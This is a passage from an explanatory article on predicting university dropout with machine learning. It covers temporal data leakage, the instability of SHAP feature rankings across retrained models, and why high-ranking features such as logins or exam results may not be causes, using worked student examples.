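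The data's cutoff date seems to matter more. Among the four studies that report an AUC, the one with the earliest cutoff date has the lowest AUC, and the one with no cutoff date has the highest. This pattern is only suggestive because the datasets differ in many other ways, but it is to be expected, since later data already contain more of a student's departure.

The method of testing also affects these figures. The Portuguese and Saudi studies balanced the numbers of leavers and stayers by adding synthetic students, made by blending the records of real ones. The Portuguese study reports its accuracy on the balanced data, and Albugami et al. describe the balancing before they describe the split into training and test students. If the test students include blends of the training students, a nearest-neighbours model can classify them easily because they resemble students in its training data.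 Nucum tested on a later cohort instead, and there adding synthetic students lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.896 to 0.874.

### Signs of leaving, or reasons for it?

Failing courses can cause a student to leave, because it costs money, lowers confidence and may block entry to later courses. But a student can also fail because she has already decided to leave. Suppose she decides in October to transfer to another university, stops handing in work and fails two exams in January. Her record looks the same as that of a student who studied hard and failed. Tutoring might help the second student but would not help the first, yet failed courses count the same way toward the ranking in both cases.

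Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics*, criticises retention models for treating missed classes and inactivity as explanations, when they may be symptoms of something deeper. The DFW rate, which leads the Tennessee ranking, is especially problematic because it counts withdrawals. A student who leaves halfway through the term and withdraws from every course has a DFW rate of 100 percent, so the feature records the departure it is supposed to predict. Similarly, withdrawal risk is one of the nine categories that Nucum's software looks for in advisers' notes, and a note that a student plans to leave predicts departure well without explaining it.

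Such signs are still useful for deciding whom to call. At the Open University, the model flagged 15 percent of students. Of those, 84 percent went on to fail, but the flagged group included only 35 percent of all who failed. An instructor who gets such a list on day 14 has time to find out what is wrong.

### Leakage in time

A feature leaks in time when it contains information recorded after the moment at which the college would use the prediction. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026) states the rule formally. If the college makes its prediction at a cutoff $t_c$, a feature $X$ is admissible only if

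$$t_{\text{obs}}(X) \le t_c$$

where $t_{\text{obs}}(X)$ is the time at which someone could first observe its value. The model should also cover only students who have not yet left at the cutoff, a group called the risk set. For example, a model for use at the end of the second semester must not include a grade average computed over the whole degree.

Running totals cause much of the trouble. Two students might each pass ten courses in their first year, after which one leaves and the other stays to graduate with forty. A table compiled years later lists their totals as 10 and 40, and a model trained on it learns to predict that a student with ten will leave. The model does well in testing because the test students' records are also complete. But when the college runs it on this year's first-year students, who have all passed about ten courses or fewer, it flags nearly all of them as likely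 to leave.

The Moroccan study reports a near-perfect AUC, but it set no prediction date. Its features include grade average, credits and courses passed over a student's whole career, and flags for whether an administrative hold ever applied. The study did remove student identifiers and keep the outcome field out of the features. The top feature, by a wide margin, is the end date of a pre-registration hold, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.902 on the log-odds scale, against 0.721 for courses passed. A shift of 1.902 multiplies or divides the odds of leaving by about 6.7.

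A pre-registration hold can block enrolment until someone resolves it. If students get such holds repeatedly, the latest hold end date shows roughly when a student last registered, and students who left years ago will have early dates. That would explain the ranking even if holds had no effect on students. A reader who used the ranking to choose what to fix might move the registration deadline. The authors caution that hold dates may reflect administrative process, and they call for tests of how much the predictions depend on those dates. When they repeated the analysis on the Portuguese data, which have no hold features, the AUC was 0.922.

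The Saudi questionnaire has a similar problem. Its "academic year" question records the current year for students who are still enrolled but the year of dropout for those who left. Someone who quit in the first year is still recorded as a first-year student after her former classmates have moved up, so early years will look risky partly because of how the question defines the year. The employment question may have the same flaw if former students reported their present jobs, since many people find work after leaving university. Albugami et al. suggest that the strain of combining work and study raises the risk of dropout. That may well be true, but the survey can't separate this effect from people taking jobs after they left.

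*CAPIRE* (2025), a study of strikes, inflation and dropout among engineering students, includes a table of the 20 most important features. An indicator of dropout itself ranks first, with a score of 0.308. The number of courses passed ranks fifth, with 0.033, and the student's ID number ranks fifteenth. The paper's text nevertheless says that the top five features are all measures of academic performance.

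Accuracy can also be inflated when no feature contains information from the future. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* shows this with data on 1,851 Hungarian students, with one row per student per semester. The models received only fixed background facts, such as home city. When the software split the rows at random, the same student could appear in both the training and the test data. By the sixth semester, a random forest reached an AUC of 1.000, in effect by matching test rows to students in the training data, and logistic regression reached 0.812. When each student's rows were kept together, logistic regression scored 0.556, barely better than guessing. Home city could therefore rank high in a model trained on randomly split rows and be almost worthless for predicting what a new student will do.

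The same study screened eight recent papers on dropout prediction. Five stated a clear prediction date, but only two clearly defined which students were still at risk on that date.

### The Portuguese dataset

Much of this literature relies on one public table of 4,424 students from the Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre. Realinho, Machado and colleagues built it from the records of students who enrolled in 17 degree programmes between 2008 and 2019, and describe it in *Predicting Student Dropout and Academic Success* (2022). It holds background information from enrolment, six features on first-semester courses and the same six for the second semester. The label is the student's status at the end of the degree's normal length (four years for nursing, three for the rest). Changing programme or institution at any point counts as dropping out.

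The dataset is meant to help identify students at risk "at an early stage of their academic path", according to its official page, *Predict Students' Dropout and Academic Success* (2021). Whether it can do so depends on when the college needs to act.

| When the college acts | What it can know | Whom the model should cover |
|---|---|---|
| At enrolment | Background and earlier qualifications | All new students |
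| After the first semester | The above, plus first-semester results | Students still enrolled at that point |
| Before the second year | The above, plus second-semester results | Students still enrolled after the first year |

Second-semester results are therefore a valid basis for deciding whom to support in the second year. They come too late to help anyone who leaves during the first year, and for those students they may only reflect the departure, since a student who left in January will have passed no second-semester courses.

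An analyst would normally solve this by removing the students who had already left, but that is difficult here because the dataset does not record when students left. It is therefore unclear exactly how many of the 1,421 dropouts were still enrolled at the end of the first year. A model that uses all the features is thus partly predicting future departures and partly detecting past ones, in unknown proportions.

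A college could instead drop the second-semester features and act half a year earlier, perhaps without losing much accuracy. *Predicting Student Dropout and Academic Success* reports a correlation of 0.904 between the numbers of courses passed in the two semesters, so the first-semester number carries much of the same information.

The 2026 study of these data recommends using first-semester performance as an early trigger for help. The timing is sensible, but the model that reached an AUC of 0.96 also used second-semester results, so its AUC does not measure how well an early trigger would work. The study also describes the label as a student's status over one academic year, but it is the student's status after three or four years.

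The timing of the fee feature is less clear. The descriptor lists it among the socioeconomic features but does not give the date when the institute recorded it. About 88 percent of the students have tuition fees up to date. Unpaid fees may mean that a student ran out of money, or that the student had already stopped attending and saw no reason to pay.

### From ranking to recommendation

Some researchers claim only to describe what predicts dropout. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* states that its early-engagement features "do not by themselves support causal claims about why dropout occurs". It treats their high rank as a check that the software worked, since the researchers had built those features to be the main indicators. Nucum is nearly as careful and concludes that first-year performance is "more strongly associated with dropout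 than most demographic characteristics". Nucum recommends no particular remedy and says only that some wrongly flagged students may still benefit from help.

The Moroccan study is harder to classify. It presents the model as a screening aid, calls for people to review the model's output and warns against automating important decisions. But because risk factors have larger SHAP values than protective factors, it also infers that "sharp negative shocks tend to precipitate dropout more than gradual supports prevent it". SHAP values describe only the model, so they cannot test this hypothesis about students.

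Shaikhanova and colleagues conclude that "behavioral engagement matters more than student background", and their system gives instructors a personalised email template for each flagged student. Their results are good evidence for deciding whom to email, but they do not show that an email about inactivity keeps anyone enrolled. The researchers leave the effectiveness of interventions to future research.

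The Portuguese and Saudi studies recommend interventions outright. The Portuguese study suggests in its discussion section that payment plans and targeted financial aid "may therefore play a critical role" in reducing departures over fees. It concludes that institutions "should prioritise early academic monitoring, implement flexible tuition payment policies" and combine academic with financial support, but it reports no new evidence between the two passages. A payment plan could help a student who is short of money, but it would do little for one who stopped paying because he had left, or whose unpaid fees and departure share another cause, such as illness.

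Albugami et al. advise universities to offer counselling, orientation before enrolment, and training for lecturers. Orientation has some connection to the ranking, because students who knew little about their subject beforehand had a higher predicted risk. The case for training lecturers is weaker. The questionnaire asked whether students were satisfied with the university and its teaching, not how well lecturers taught, and satisfaction made only a moderate contribution when the researchers selected features. The recommendations may all be good, but they seem to be based more on general knowledge of student support than on the model.

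Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a low rank. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which concerns test results in Brazilian schools rather than retention, suggests that school leaders might reassess their teacher training if SHAP gives it little importance. But if nearly all the teachers in the data had similar training, the feature can rank near the bottom even if the training works well, because the model has almost no variation to learn from.

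## Would the same ranking come out a second time?

If a college retrains its model on the same students with the same software, it may get almost the same risk scores but a different feature ranking. This is most likely when several features carry nearly the same information, as many do in student records. For example, the top four features in Nucum's Tennessee ranking all summarise the same set of grades.

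### How boosting picks a favourite

In the earlier example with five students, cuts on grade average and logins fitted equally well, and an arbitrary rule decided which feature got the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that such arbitrary choices build up as the model adds trees. Suppose features A and B carry nearly the same information about who leaves.

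1. The first tree needs only one of them. A tiny difference in fit, often due to the random sample of students or columns that the software draws for each tree, makes it choose A.
2. The tree's predictions remove part of the signal that A and B share, so both are less useful for explaining the remaining errors.
3. A keeps a slight advantage, because the first tree captured its signal only in part and the remaining errors still fit A a little better than B.
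4. Over hundreds of trees the advantage compounds, and A collects most of the credit.

With a different random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices), B may go first and collect the credit instead.

Caraker and colleagues tested this on simulated data with groups of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9 within each group. They measured how much of a group's importance went to its top feature. In a single boosted model, that share rose steadily as they added trees. When they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. In a companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), they derive that the favoured feature should get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many cuts as its rival, where $\rho$ is the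 correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that ratio is 5.3, but in their simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings and discards the less accurate ones. It then selects up to 30 of the remaining models that rely on different features and averages their SHAP values. A simpler alternative averages 30 models that differ only in their random seed. The table shows how well the rankings from 50 repeated runs agreed, measured by rank correlation (1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relation).

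| Data | One tuned model | One model of about 15,000 trees | Average over 30 seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, features unrelated | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | not reported | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | not reported | 0.862 | 0.925 |

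Averaging makes little difference for the simulated data and the house prices, but a huge difference for the breast cancer data. The breast cancer dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of them correlate above 0.9 because radius, perimeter and area are almost the same thing. A student dataset with several versions of the grade average may behave more like the breast cancer data than the house prices.

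The very large model had the least stable rankings, which Caraker and colleagues interpret as a sign of first-mover bias. But it also predicted worse than the other models, and its rankings were less stable even when the features were unrelated, so some of the instability probably has another cause.

A high correlation over a whole ranking can also hide changes in the top five features, which are the ones people act on. In the simulation with features correlated at 0.9, rankings from single tuned models had a rank correlation of 0.958, but the overlap between their top fives was only about 0.55.

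### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking method can avoid this problem while keeping three properties that people usually want. The notation $\varphi_j(f)$ means the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$.

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training could have produced.
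- It is complete if it puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ matters more and another model $f'$ in which $k$ does. Statisticians call this the Rashomon property. The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must order the two features, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for $f'$. But $k$ matters more in $f'$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$.

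The theorem depends largely on the assumption that either of two correlated features can rank higher when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues argue that this must happen when the two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training procedure has a random element and favours neither. Each feature then ranks higher half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models. Real features are rarely so symmetrical, and we can't tell from the theorem alone how often a real pair will swap.

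Researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data to see whether the ranking would repeat. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", correlate at 0.98, and they swapped order 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of this may come from the data, because each run changed the training-test split as well as the seed. When the researchers fixed the split and varied only the seed, the share of feature pairs whose order flipped more than 10 percent of the time fell from 37 to 23 percent.

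Highly correlated features don't always swap ranks. Mean area and mean concave points correlate at 0.82 in the same data, but their order flipped only 2 percent of the time because their importance differs clearly. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. It is less clear how much importance must differ for the order to be stable. Features correlated at 0.9 whose true effects differed by 0.2 flipped 48 percent of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

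The problem is common. The researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 68 percent of the datasets at least one pair of correlated features switched order more than 10 percent of the time. Among datasets with 20 or more features, 93 percent had such a pair. A dataset counts if it has just one such pair, so these figures don't mean that most rankings are worthless.

An analyst can remove the instability by switching off all random sampling, which made XGBoost return the same ranking for all 50 seeds. The ranking is then reproducible but no less arbitrary. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and trained on different random samples of 80 percent of the cases, 45 pairs became unstable, compared with 67 when they varied XGBoost's own sampling. A college's training data changes in a similar way every year, when the college adds a new cohort and drops an old one.

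### Ranking groups of features

The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking that orders groups of related features but leaves the features within each group tied, because such a ranking isn't complete in the theorem's sense. In a simulation with four groups of five features, correlated at 0.9 within groups, Caraker and colleagues found that features in the same group swapped order in 48 percent of comparisons, while features from different groups did so in less than 2 percent. So a college may be able to rely on a ranking that puts first-year grades above activity on the course site, even if grade average and failed courses keep swapping order within the grades group.

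But the proof applies to any two items that training can rank either way. Two groups with similar total importance can also swap places, so grouping does not solve the problem for that pair.

The simulation was also simpler than a student record because its groups were unrelated to one another. In a student record, attendance correlates with logins, logins with submitted assignments, and assignments with grades, so someone has to decide where one group ends. The paper suggests grouping features that correlate above 0.5, but its analysis of German credit data uses 0.3. Too low a threshold may merge most of the record into a single group, leaving nothing to rank, while too high a threshold leaves unstable pairs. Setting the groups before seeing any ranking at least prevents the analyst from choosing them to suit the result.

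The analyst also needs to score the group as a whole. With SHAP, the analyst can add up the values of the group's features for each student before taking the absolute value, so that opposite contributions cancel. With accuracy-based measures, the analyst can shuffle or remove the whole group at once.

### Changing the model or the explanation

Boosted trees can also give quite stable rankings. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether 5,964 shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. They retrained each type of model on 20 different splits of the data and compared the top five features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two top-five lists that share four features score 4/6 = 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7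 = 0.43.

Boosted trees averaged 0.80 and random forests 0.76, so two runs usually shared at least four of their top five features. One small neural network scored only 0.38. The freight data may be an easy case because few features were likely to rank near the top. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators for countries and product groups, and the boosted trees relied mainly on the other four: quantity, unit price, weight and value.

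Between types of model, the average overlap was 0.44, and pairs ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00, even though all the models had accuracies between 83.3 and 86.8 percent. The linear model and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on destination countries, while the tree models relied on features of the shipments themselves. Balfaqih and Arief also checked that the rankings described their models correctly. Replacing a model's top five features with average values changed its predictions by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. So the rankings disagreed because the models worked differently.

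This is consistent with the benchmark in which eight types of model all relied most on students' participation over time, because models can agree on a kind of feature much more easily than on five particular ones. Logistic regression predicted about as well as boosted trees in Tennessee and at the Open University, so those institutions have little reason, based on accuracy, to trust one model's top five over the other's. Balfaqih and Arief suggest acting on features that lead in every candidate model, and treating a feature that leads in only one as a hypothesis. They warn against reading either kind of feature as a cause.

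Even with a single model, the ranking depends on the method of explanation. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict who would pass five massive open online courses, then explained the same predictions for the same students with five methods. Two were versions of SHAP. A third, LIME, fits a simple model around one student's record, and the other two, DiCE and CEM, search for changes to the record that would or would not alter the prediction. The families of methods disagreed about which features mattered, and the choice of method affected the importance scores more than the choice of course did. An instructor comparing two published rankings could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between courses.

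Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods serve different purposes. SHAP explains the prediction a student received, while DiCE searches for a small change that would turn a predicted fail into a pass. A bad midterm may account for most of a student's low prediction, even if the smallest change that would reverse it is a few more points on three homework assignments.

Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*. They studied 244 students in a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, using a neural network that takes up to 42 assessment scores in order. They explained its predictions with a version of SHAP and with DiCE after every score from the fifth onward. Repeating the explanations also tests whether a ranking from week five still holds in week ten, which matters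 if an instructor is to act in week five. When both methods identify the same assessments for a struggling student, the instructor starts with those. Otherwise, the instructor has to choose between the two explanations. Lu and colleagues have more confidence in assessments that both methods identify, but they don't treat agreement as evidence of cause, since both methods can pick up the same statistical pattern.

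### Next year's students

A ranking may also change because the students or the university have changed. If a university moves its lectures online, logins will mean something different than they did the year before. Lu and colleagues describe a study by Tiukhova et al. (2024) that compared SHAP rankings over several academic years, looking for predictors that stay important from cohort to cohort.

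Such a comparison needs a baseline, because small cohorts give different rankings even when nothing has changed. The Milwaukee course had the same instructor, syllabus and schedule in all four semesters, but only about 61 students in each. If its 42 assessments were ranked separately for each semester, the rankings would differ a lot by chance. An analyst should therefore check whether the rankings from two cohorts differ more than those from two random samples of one cohort.

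Caraker and colleagues simulated a slower kind of drift by retraining a model 50 times on a dataset with features correlated at 0.9, adding 5 percent noise each time. By the 31st round, the ranking's correlation with the original had fallen from 1.00 to 0.18, and at the end it was 0.42. Real records don't decay like this, but the result is a reason to recompute a ranking that is several years old before continuing to use it.

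### Bootstrap intervals and averages

The most direct way to see how far a ranking can be trusted is to produce it many times, which a college can do by bootstrapping the data it already has.

1. Draw a random sample of students with replacement, as large as the original, so that some students appear several times and about 37 percent not at all.
2. Train the model again from the beginning, including any tuning.
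3. Compute the importance scores on the students who were left out, and rank the features.
4. Repeat this many times, and report for each feature the range of ranks that covers, say, the middle 90 percent of the runs.

Suppose the rank interval is 1 to 3 for grade average, 1 to 4 for failed courses and 6 to 12 for logins. The college can then say that logins rank below both academic features, but not which of those two ranks first. To check, the analyst can count the runs in which grade average ranks higher than failed courses. If it does in 97 percent of runs, the order is fairly clear, but 55 percent would be close to a coin toss.

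Step 2 is essential. In a simulation with features correlated at 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that the order of related features flipped in 18.7 percent of comparisons between single models. Resampling only the cases to be explained, without retraining, left the flip rate at 18.8 percent. Averaging 25 retrained models cut it to 3.7 percent. Another method left features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped. Its flip rate was 3.1 percent, but it ranked only about 55 percent of the pairs.

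Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use the bootstrap to estimate a distribution for each feature's total SHAP score, and then rank the features by

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ scores zero, $m_j$ is its median score in the other runs, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its scores. A feature ranks high if it is used often, has a large influence and varies little. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which only ten carried any signal, 1,000 bootstrap runs put eight of the ten in the top 12. Ten runs did the same, although they ranked the weakest signals much lower.

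In a single run, the strongest signal scored zero. That failure is probably not typical, since the same feature never scored zero in the 1,000 bootstrap runs. The result for ten runs is more useful to a college because it suggests that even a modest number of repeats can help a lot.

Caraker and colleagues offer a quicker summary in the first-mover paper, the Feature Stability Index:

$$\text{FSI}_j = \frac{\text{average spread of feature } j\text{'s SHAP values across models}}{\text{average importance of feature } j}$$

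They recommend plotting the index against importance. Features high on both are supposed to belong to a correlated group, and important features with a low index are called "robust drivers". But in their simulations the index had an almost perfect inverse relationship with true importance, even when the features were unrelated, so a high value may only mean that a feature is weak. In the breast cancer data, the plot also labels both worst area and worst perimeter as robust drivers, though they swapped order 48 percent of the time in the companion paper. Both labels are defensible because each feature is reliably important, but the plot doesn't show that their order is arbitrary, whereas a count of how often each pair swaps does.

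Averaging over models helps with many pairs, and the number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. If their importance differs by $\Delta$ on average, and the difference has standard deviation $\sigma$ from model to model, an average over $M$ models reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. Keeping the chance of the wrong order below 5 percent then requires

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

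For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so a college with such a pair would need to average about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the order of the two features still flipped 30 percent of the time. The researchers had only 50 models, so they could compute only one average of 50 and couldn't test whether the order would flip at that size. Unless the order of two such features matters, a college can report a tie and avoid training that many models.

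If advisers work from one model's scores, that model's own ranking reflects how it produces them more faithfully than an average ranking across models, which doesn't describe any model in use. This is true even if the model ranks one of two related features higher for arbitrary reasons. The average is the better guide to what models trained on these data have in common.

### Stable rankings and causes

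A ranking can be stable without being informative. A method that gave every feature the same score, for example, would produce the same result every time. More realistically, a ranking can be stable because every model finds the same misleading pattern. The end date of the registration hold, which came first in the Moroccan ranking, would probably come first again after any number of retrainings, because the link between old hold dates and departed students is in the records. Averaging 200 models removes only the random variation between training runs.

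Averaging can even make a useless target look better. Suppose attendance helps students stay, while logins have no effect and merely rise and fall with attendance. A single model might assign all the importance to attendance. Averaging over many models would split the importance between the two, and a grouped ranking would report a tie. Both results accurately describe prediction, because either feature can substitute for the other in estimating who will leave. For that purpose, as Caraker and colleagues advise, an analyst can keep any feature in the group. But a college that took the tie to mean it could work on whichever feature was cheaper to change might spend a year sending login reminders without retaining any more students.

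## Why can a feature rank high when changing it would not help?

A feature ranks high when it helps a model separate leavers from stayers, and it can do that without affecting whether students leave. *Causal Inference and Bias in Learning Analytics* (Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler, 2022) outlines three pitfalls for research on student data: confounding, collider bias and overcontrol, which means holding a mediator fixed. Retention data have two more, because students who have decided to leave behave differently before they go, and colleges give extra help to students already struggling.

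### A simulation with known effects

Nobody knows the true effect of every feature in a real student record, so it is hard to tell how far a ranking misleads. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 10,000 customers of a subscription product and writing the formula that determines who renews. They then trained XGBoost to predict renewal from eight recorded features. They left out two variables that also affect renewal: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

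Discounts, advertising and bug reports topped the SHAP ranking. The table compares what the model learned about five of the features with their true effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts go with fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising spend | More advertising goes with more renewals | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports go with more renewals | None, and running into bugs lowers renewal |
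| Regional economy | A better economy goes with more renewals | Increase, much as the model learned |
| Sales calls | More calls go with slightly more renewals | Larger increase than the model learned |

A company that acted on the top three features would cut discounts, buy more advertising and add bugs to its product. Cutting discounts and adding bugs would lose customers, and the advertising would achieve nothing. The error about bugs is easy to catch because nobody would add them on purpose. But as Dillon and colleagues point out, the advertising result looks sensible, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

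### Unmeasured confounders

Suppose half the students at a college are committed to their degree. Of these, 80 percent log in to the course site often, compared with 20 percent of the others. However often they log in, 90 percent of committed students stay, compared with 60 percent of the others. For 1,000 students, the records look like this.

| | Log in often | Log in rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 400 students, 360 stay | 100 students, 90 stay |
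| Not committed | 100 students, 60 stay | 400 students, 240 stay |
| Everyone | 500 students, 420 stay (84%) | 500 students, 330 stay (66%) |

The college's data has no column for commitment, so its model can use only the rates in the bottom row. It predicts a 16 percent risk of leaving for students who log in often and 34 percent for those who don't, which gives logins a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.09. An administrator might expect that getting the 500 infrequent users to log in often would keep 18 percent of them, or 90 students, from leaving.

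It would keep none. Write $do(\text{often})$ for an action that makes everyone log in often, as opposed to observing who does so already:

$$P(\text{stay} \mid \text{often}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

$$P(\text{stay} \mid do(\text{often})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

The two lines use the same retention rates and differ only in the mix of students. Most students who choose to log in often are committed, but requiring students to log in does not change how committed they are.

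If the college could record commitment exactly, a good model would predict from it alone and give logins no importance. With a rough measure, logins would still help predict who stays. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. Among the students it classifies as committed, 88 percent of frequent users stay enrolled, compared with 75 percent of the others, so the gap shrinks only from 18 points to 13. A ranking can therefore mislead even when the records include a measure of commitment.

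Cohausz (2024) gives a similar example in *Thinking Causally in EDM*, a tutorial on causal diagrams for educational data mining. Motivated students do additional exercises and also pass their exams. A feature-importance method will mark the exercises as important, but in this example recommending them to everyone would not raise the pass rate. Cohausz had earlier described a subtler case, in which a model links weakness on some older material to getting stuck on a new topic. The link may exist only because a previous course covered both topics, in which case revising the older material would not help much, even though it sounds like reasonable advice.

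In the Microsoft simulation, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they also report a larger share of the bugs they find. Their need increases renewal by more than the bugs reduce it. A college might see the same pattern with emails to lecturers, if committed students send the most.

### Measured confounders and redundant features

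The advertising result is different because the data included the information needed to avoid the mistake. In the simulation, the company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or have recently received an upgrade. Product use and upgrades both affect renewal, and both were in the data, but XGBoost still relied on advertising because one column that summarises two causes lets it predict well with a simpler set of trees.

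Suppose a course site awards badges for attending class and for handing in work on time. Suppose also that both habits help students stay, but the badges have no effect on retention. A few splits on the number of badges can replace many splits on attendance and submissions, so badges may well rank first, at least in some training runs. The college could double the number of badges it awards without retaining any more students.

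Ordinary accuracy tests do not show whether changing a high-ranking feature would help. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) simulated a factory in which larger batches need more workers and more energy, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. When XGBoost predicted energy use from all the features, its SHAP ranking put the number of workers third, after batch size and productivity. Zapata Gonzalez also built a second version for comparison that followed the true causal links.

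| XGBoost version | Error on new batches | Error when every batch size is set to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| Only true causes | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The misleading model did slightly better on new batches from the same factory. Its weakness appeared only when someone changed how the factory worked, and a college makes the same kind of change to its own workings when it intervenes. The second version used a correct causal diagram, which nobody has for a real college. Still, when the confounders are in the records, analysts can try to remove their influence with methods such as adjustment and double machine learning.

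### Mediators

The table of 1,000 students can also describe a college where the obvious intervention works. In this version, "attend regularly" replaces "log in often", and "passed first-term mathematics" replaces "committed". Attendance helps students pass, and 80 percent of regular attenders do, compared with 20 percent of the others. Of those who pass, 90 percent stay, while 60 percent of those who fail do. Every number in the table is unchanged, so again 84 percent of regular attenders stay, compared with 66 percent of the others.

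If nothing else influences both attendance and results, attendance causes all of this 18-point gap. Getting everyone to attend regularly would then raise the pass rate to 80 percent and retention from 75 to 84 percent, whereas getting everyone to log in at the first college changed nothing.

At the second college, a good model with both columns predicts from exam results alone, because attendance adds nothing once the result is known. Exam results get a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.15 and attendance gets 0. At the first college, commitment would likewise get 0.15 and logins 0 if both were recorded. No importance measure can distinguish the colleges, since their data are the same. Distinguishing them requires knowing from outside the data that attendance comes before the exam and affects the result, while commitment comes before logins and affects them.

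The exam result ranks first here and does affect whether students stay, but the college cannot directly set it to "pass". It could lower the pass mark. That might help if students leave because a fail bars them from later courses, but probably not if they leave because they cannot follow the material. The effect of changing a mediator such as the exam result therefore depends on how the college changes it.

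Sales calls lose credit in the same way in the Microsoft simulation. Each call counts as one interaction with the customer, and the formula gives an interaction three times as much direct weight as a call. With both columns in the model, interactions got most of the credit for the calls' effect. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came much closer to the true effect. Leaving a column out is the right correction if it is a mediator but makes things worse if it is a confounder, so the analyst has to know which it is.

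### Colliders

A feature can also gain importance through a collider, a variable that two others influence. Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, 60 on average, and $Y$ is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise the reading.

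A doctor who knows only what the patient ate learns nothing, and the probability of diabetes stays at 15 percent. Once the reading is also known, breakfast matters a great deal:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)}}$$

For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97 percent after a light breakfast ($C = 30$), 21 percent after an average one and 0.2 percent after a heavy one ($C = 90$). A heavy breakfast is enough to explain the high reading without diabetes.

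The Shapley value of breakfast is its average contribution over the two orders in which breakfast and glucose can enter. If breakfast enters before glucose, it contributes nothing. If it enters after glucose, a heavy breakfast lowers the predicted probability. A heavy breakfast therefore has a negative Shapley value, and a careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe calculate with conditional probabilities and do not explain a particular trained model. But a boosted model that predicted well would learn the same probabilities, so its SHAP values would show the same pattern.

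A collider can even make a real risk factor look protective. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a model predicts diabetes in fasting patients from glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. On its own, a high body mass index is associated with more diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative because both blood measures depend on body mass index as well as on diabetes.

The student version involves jobs and grades. Suppose 20 percent of students have lost interest in their degree, and 60 percent of these leave, compared with 10 percent of the others. Half of each group have a demanding job, which has no effect on leaving. Among students who have lost interest, 90 percent have low grades, whether or not they have a demanding job. Among interested students, 50 percent of those with a demanding job have low grades, compared with 10 percent of those without one. These figures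 give the following shares of students who leave.

| | Demanding job | No demanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Low grades | 26% | 45% |
| Adequate grades | 12% | 11% |
| All students | 20% | 20% |

Having a job makes no difference to retention overall, but among students with low grades it seems to protect strongly against dropping out. Many of those with jobs are still interested in their studies and have low grades because they work, while those without jobs have probably lost interest. Using this pattern improves the predictions of a model that includes both jobs and grades, but it would be a bad reason to advise a failing student to work more hours.

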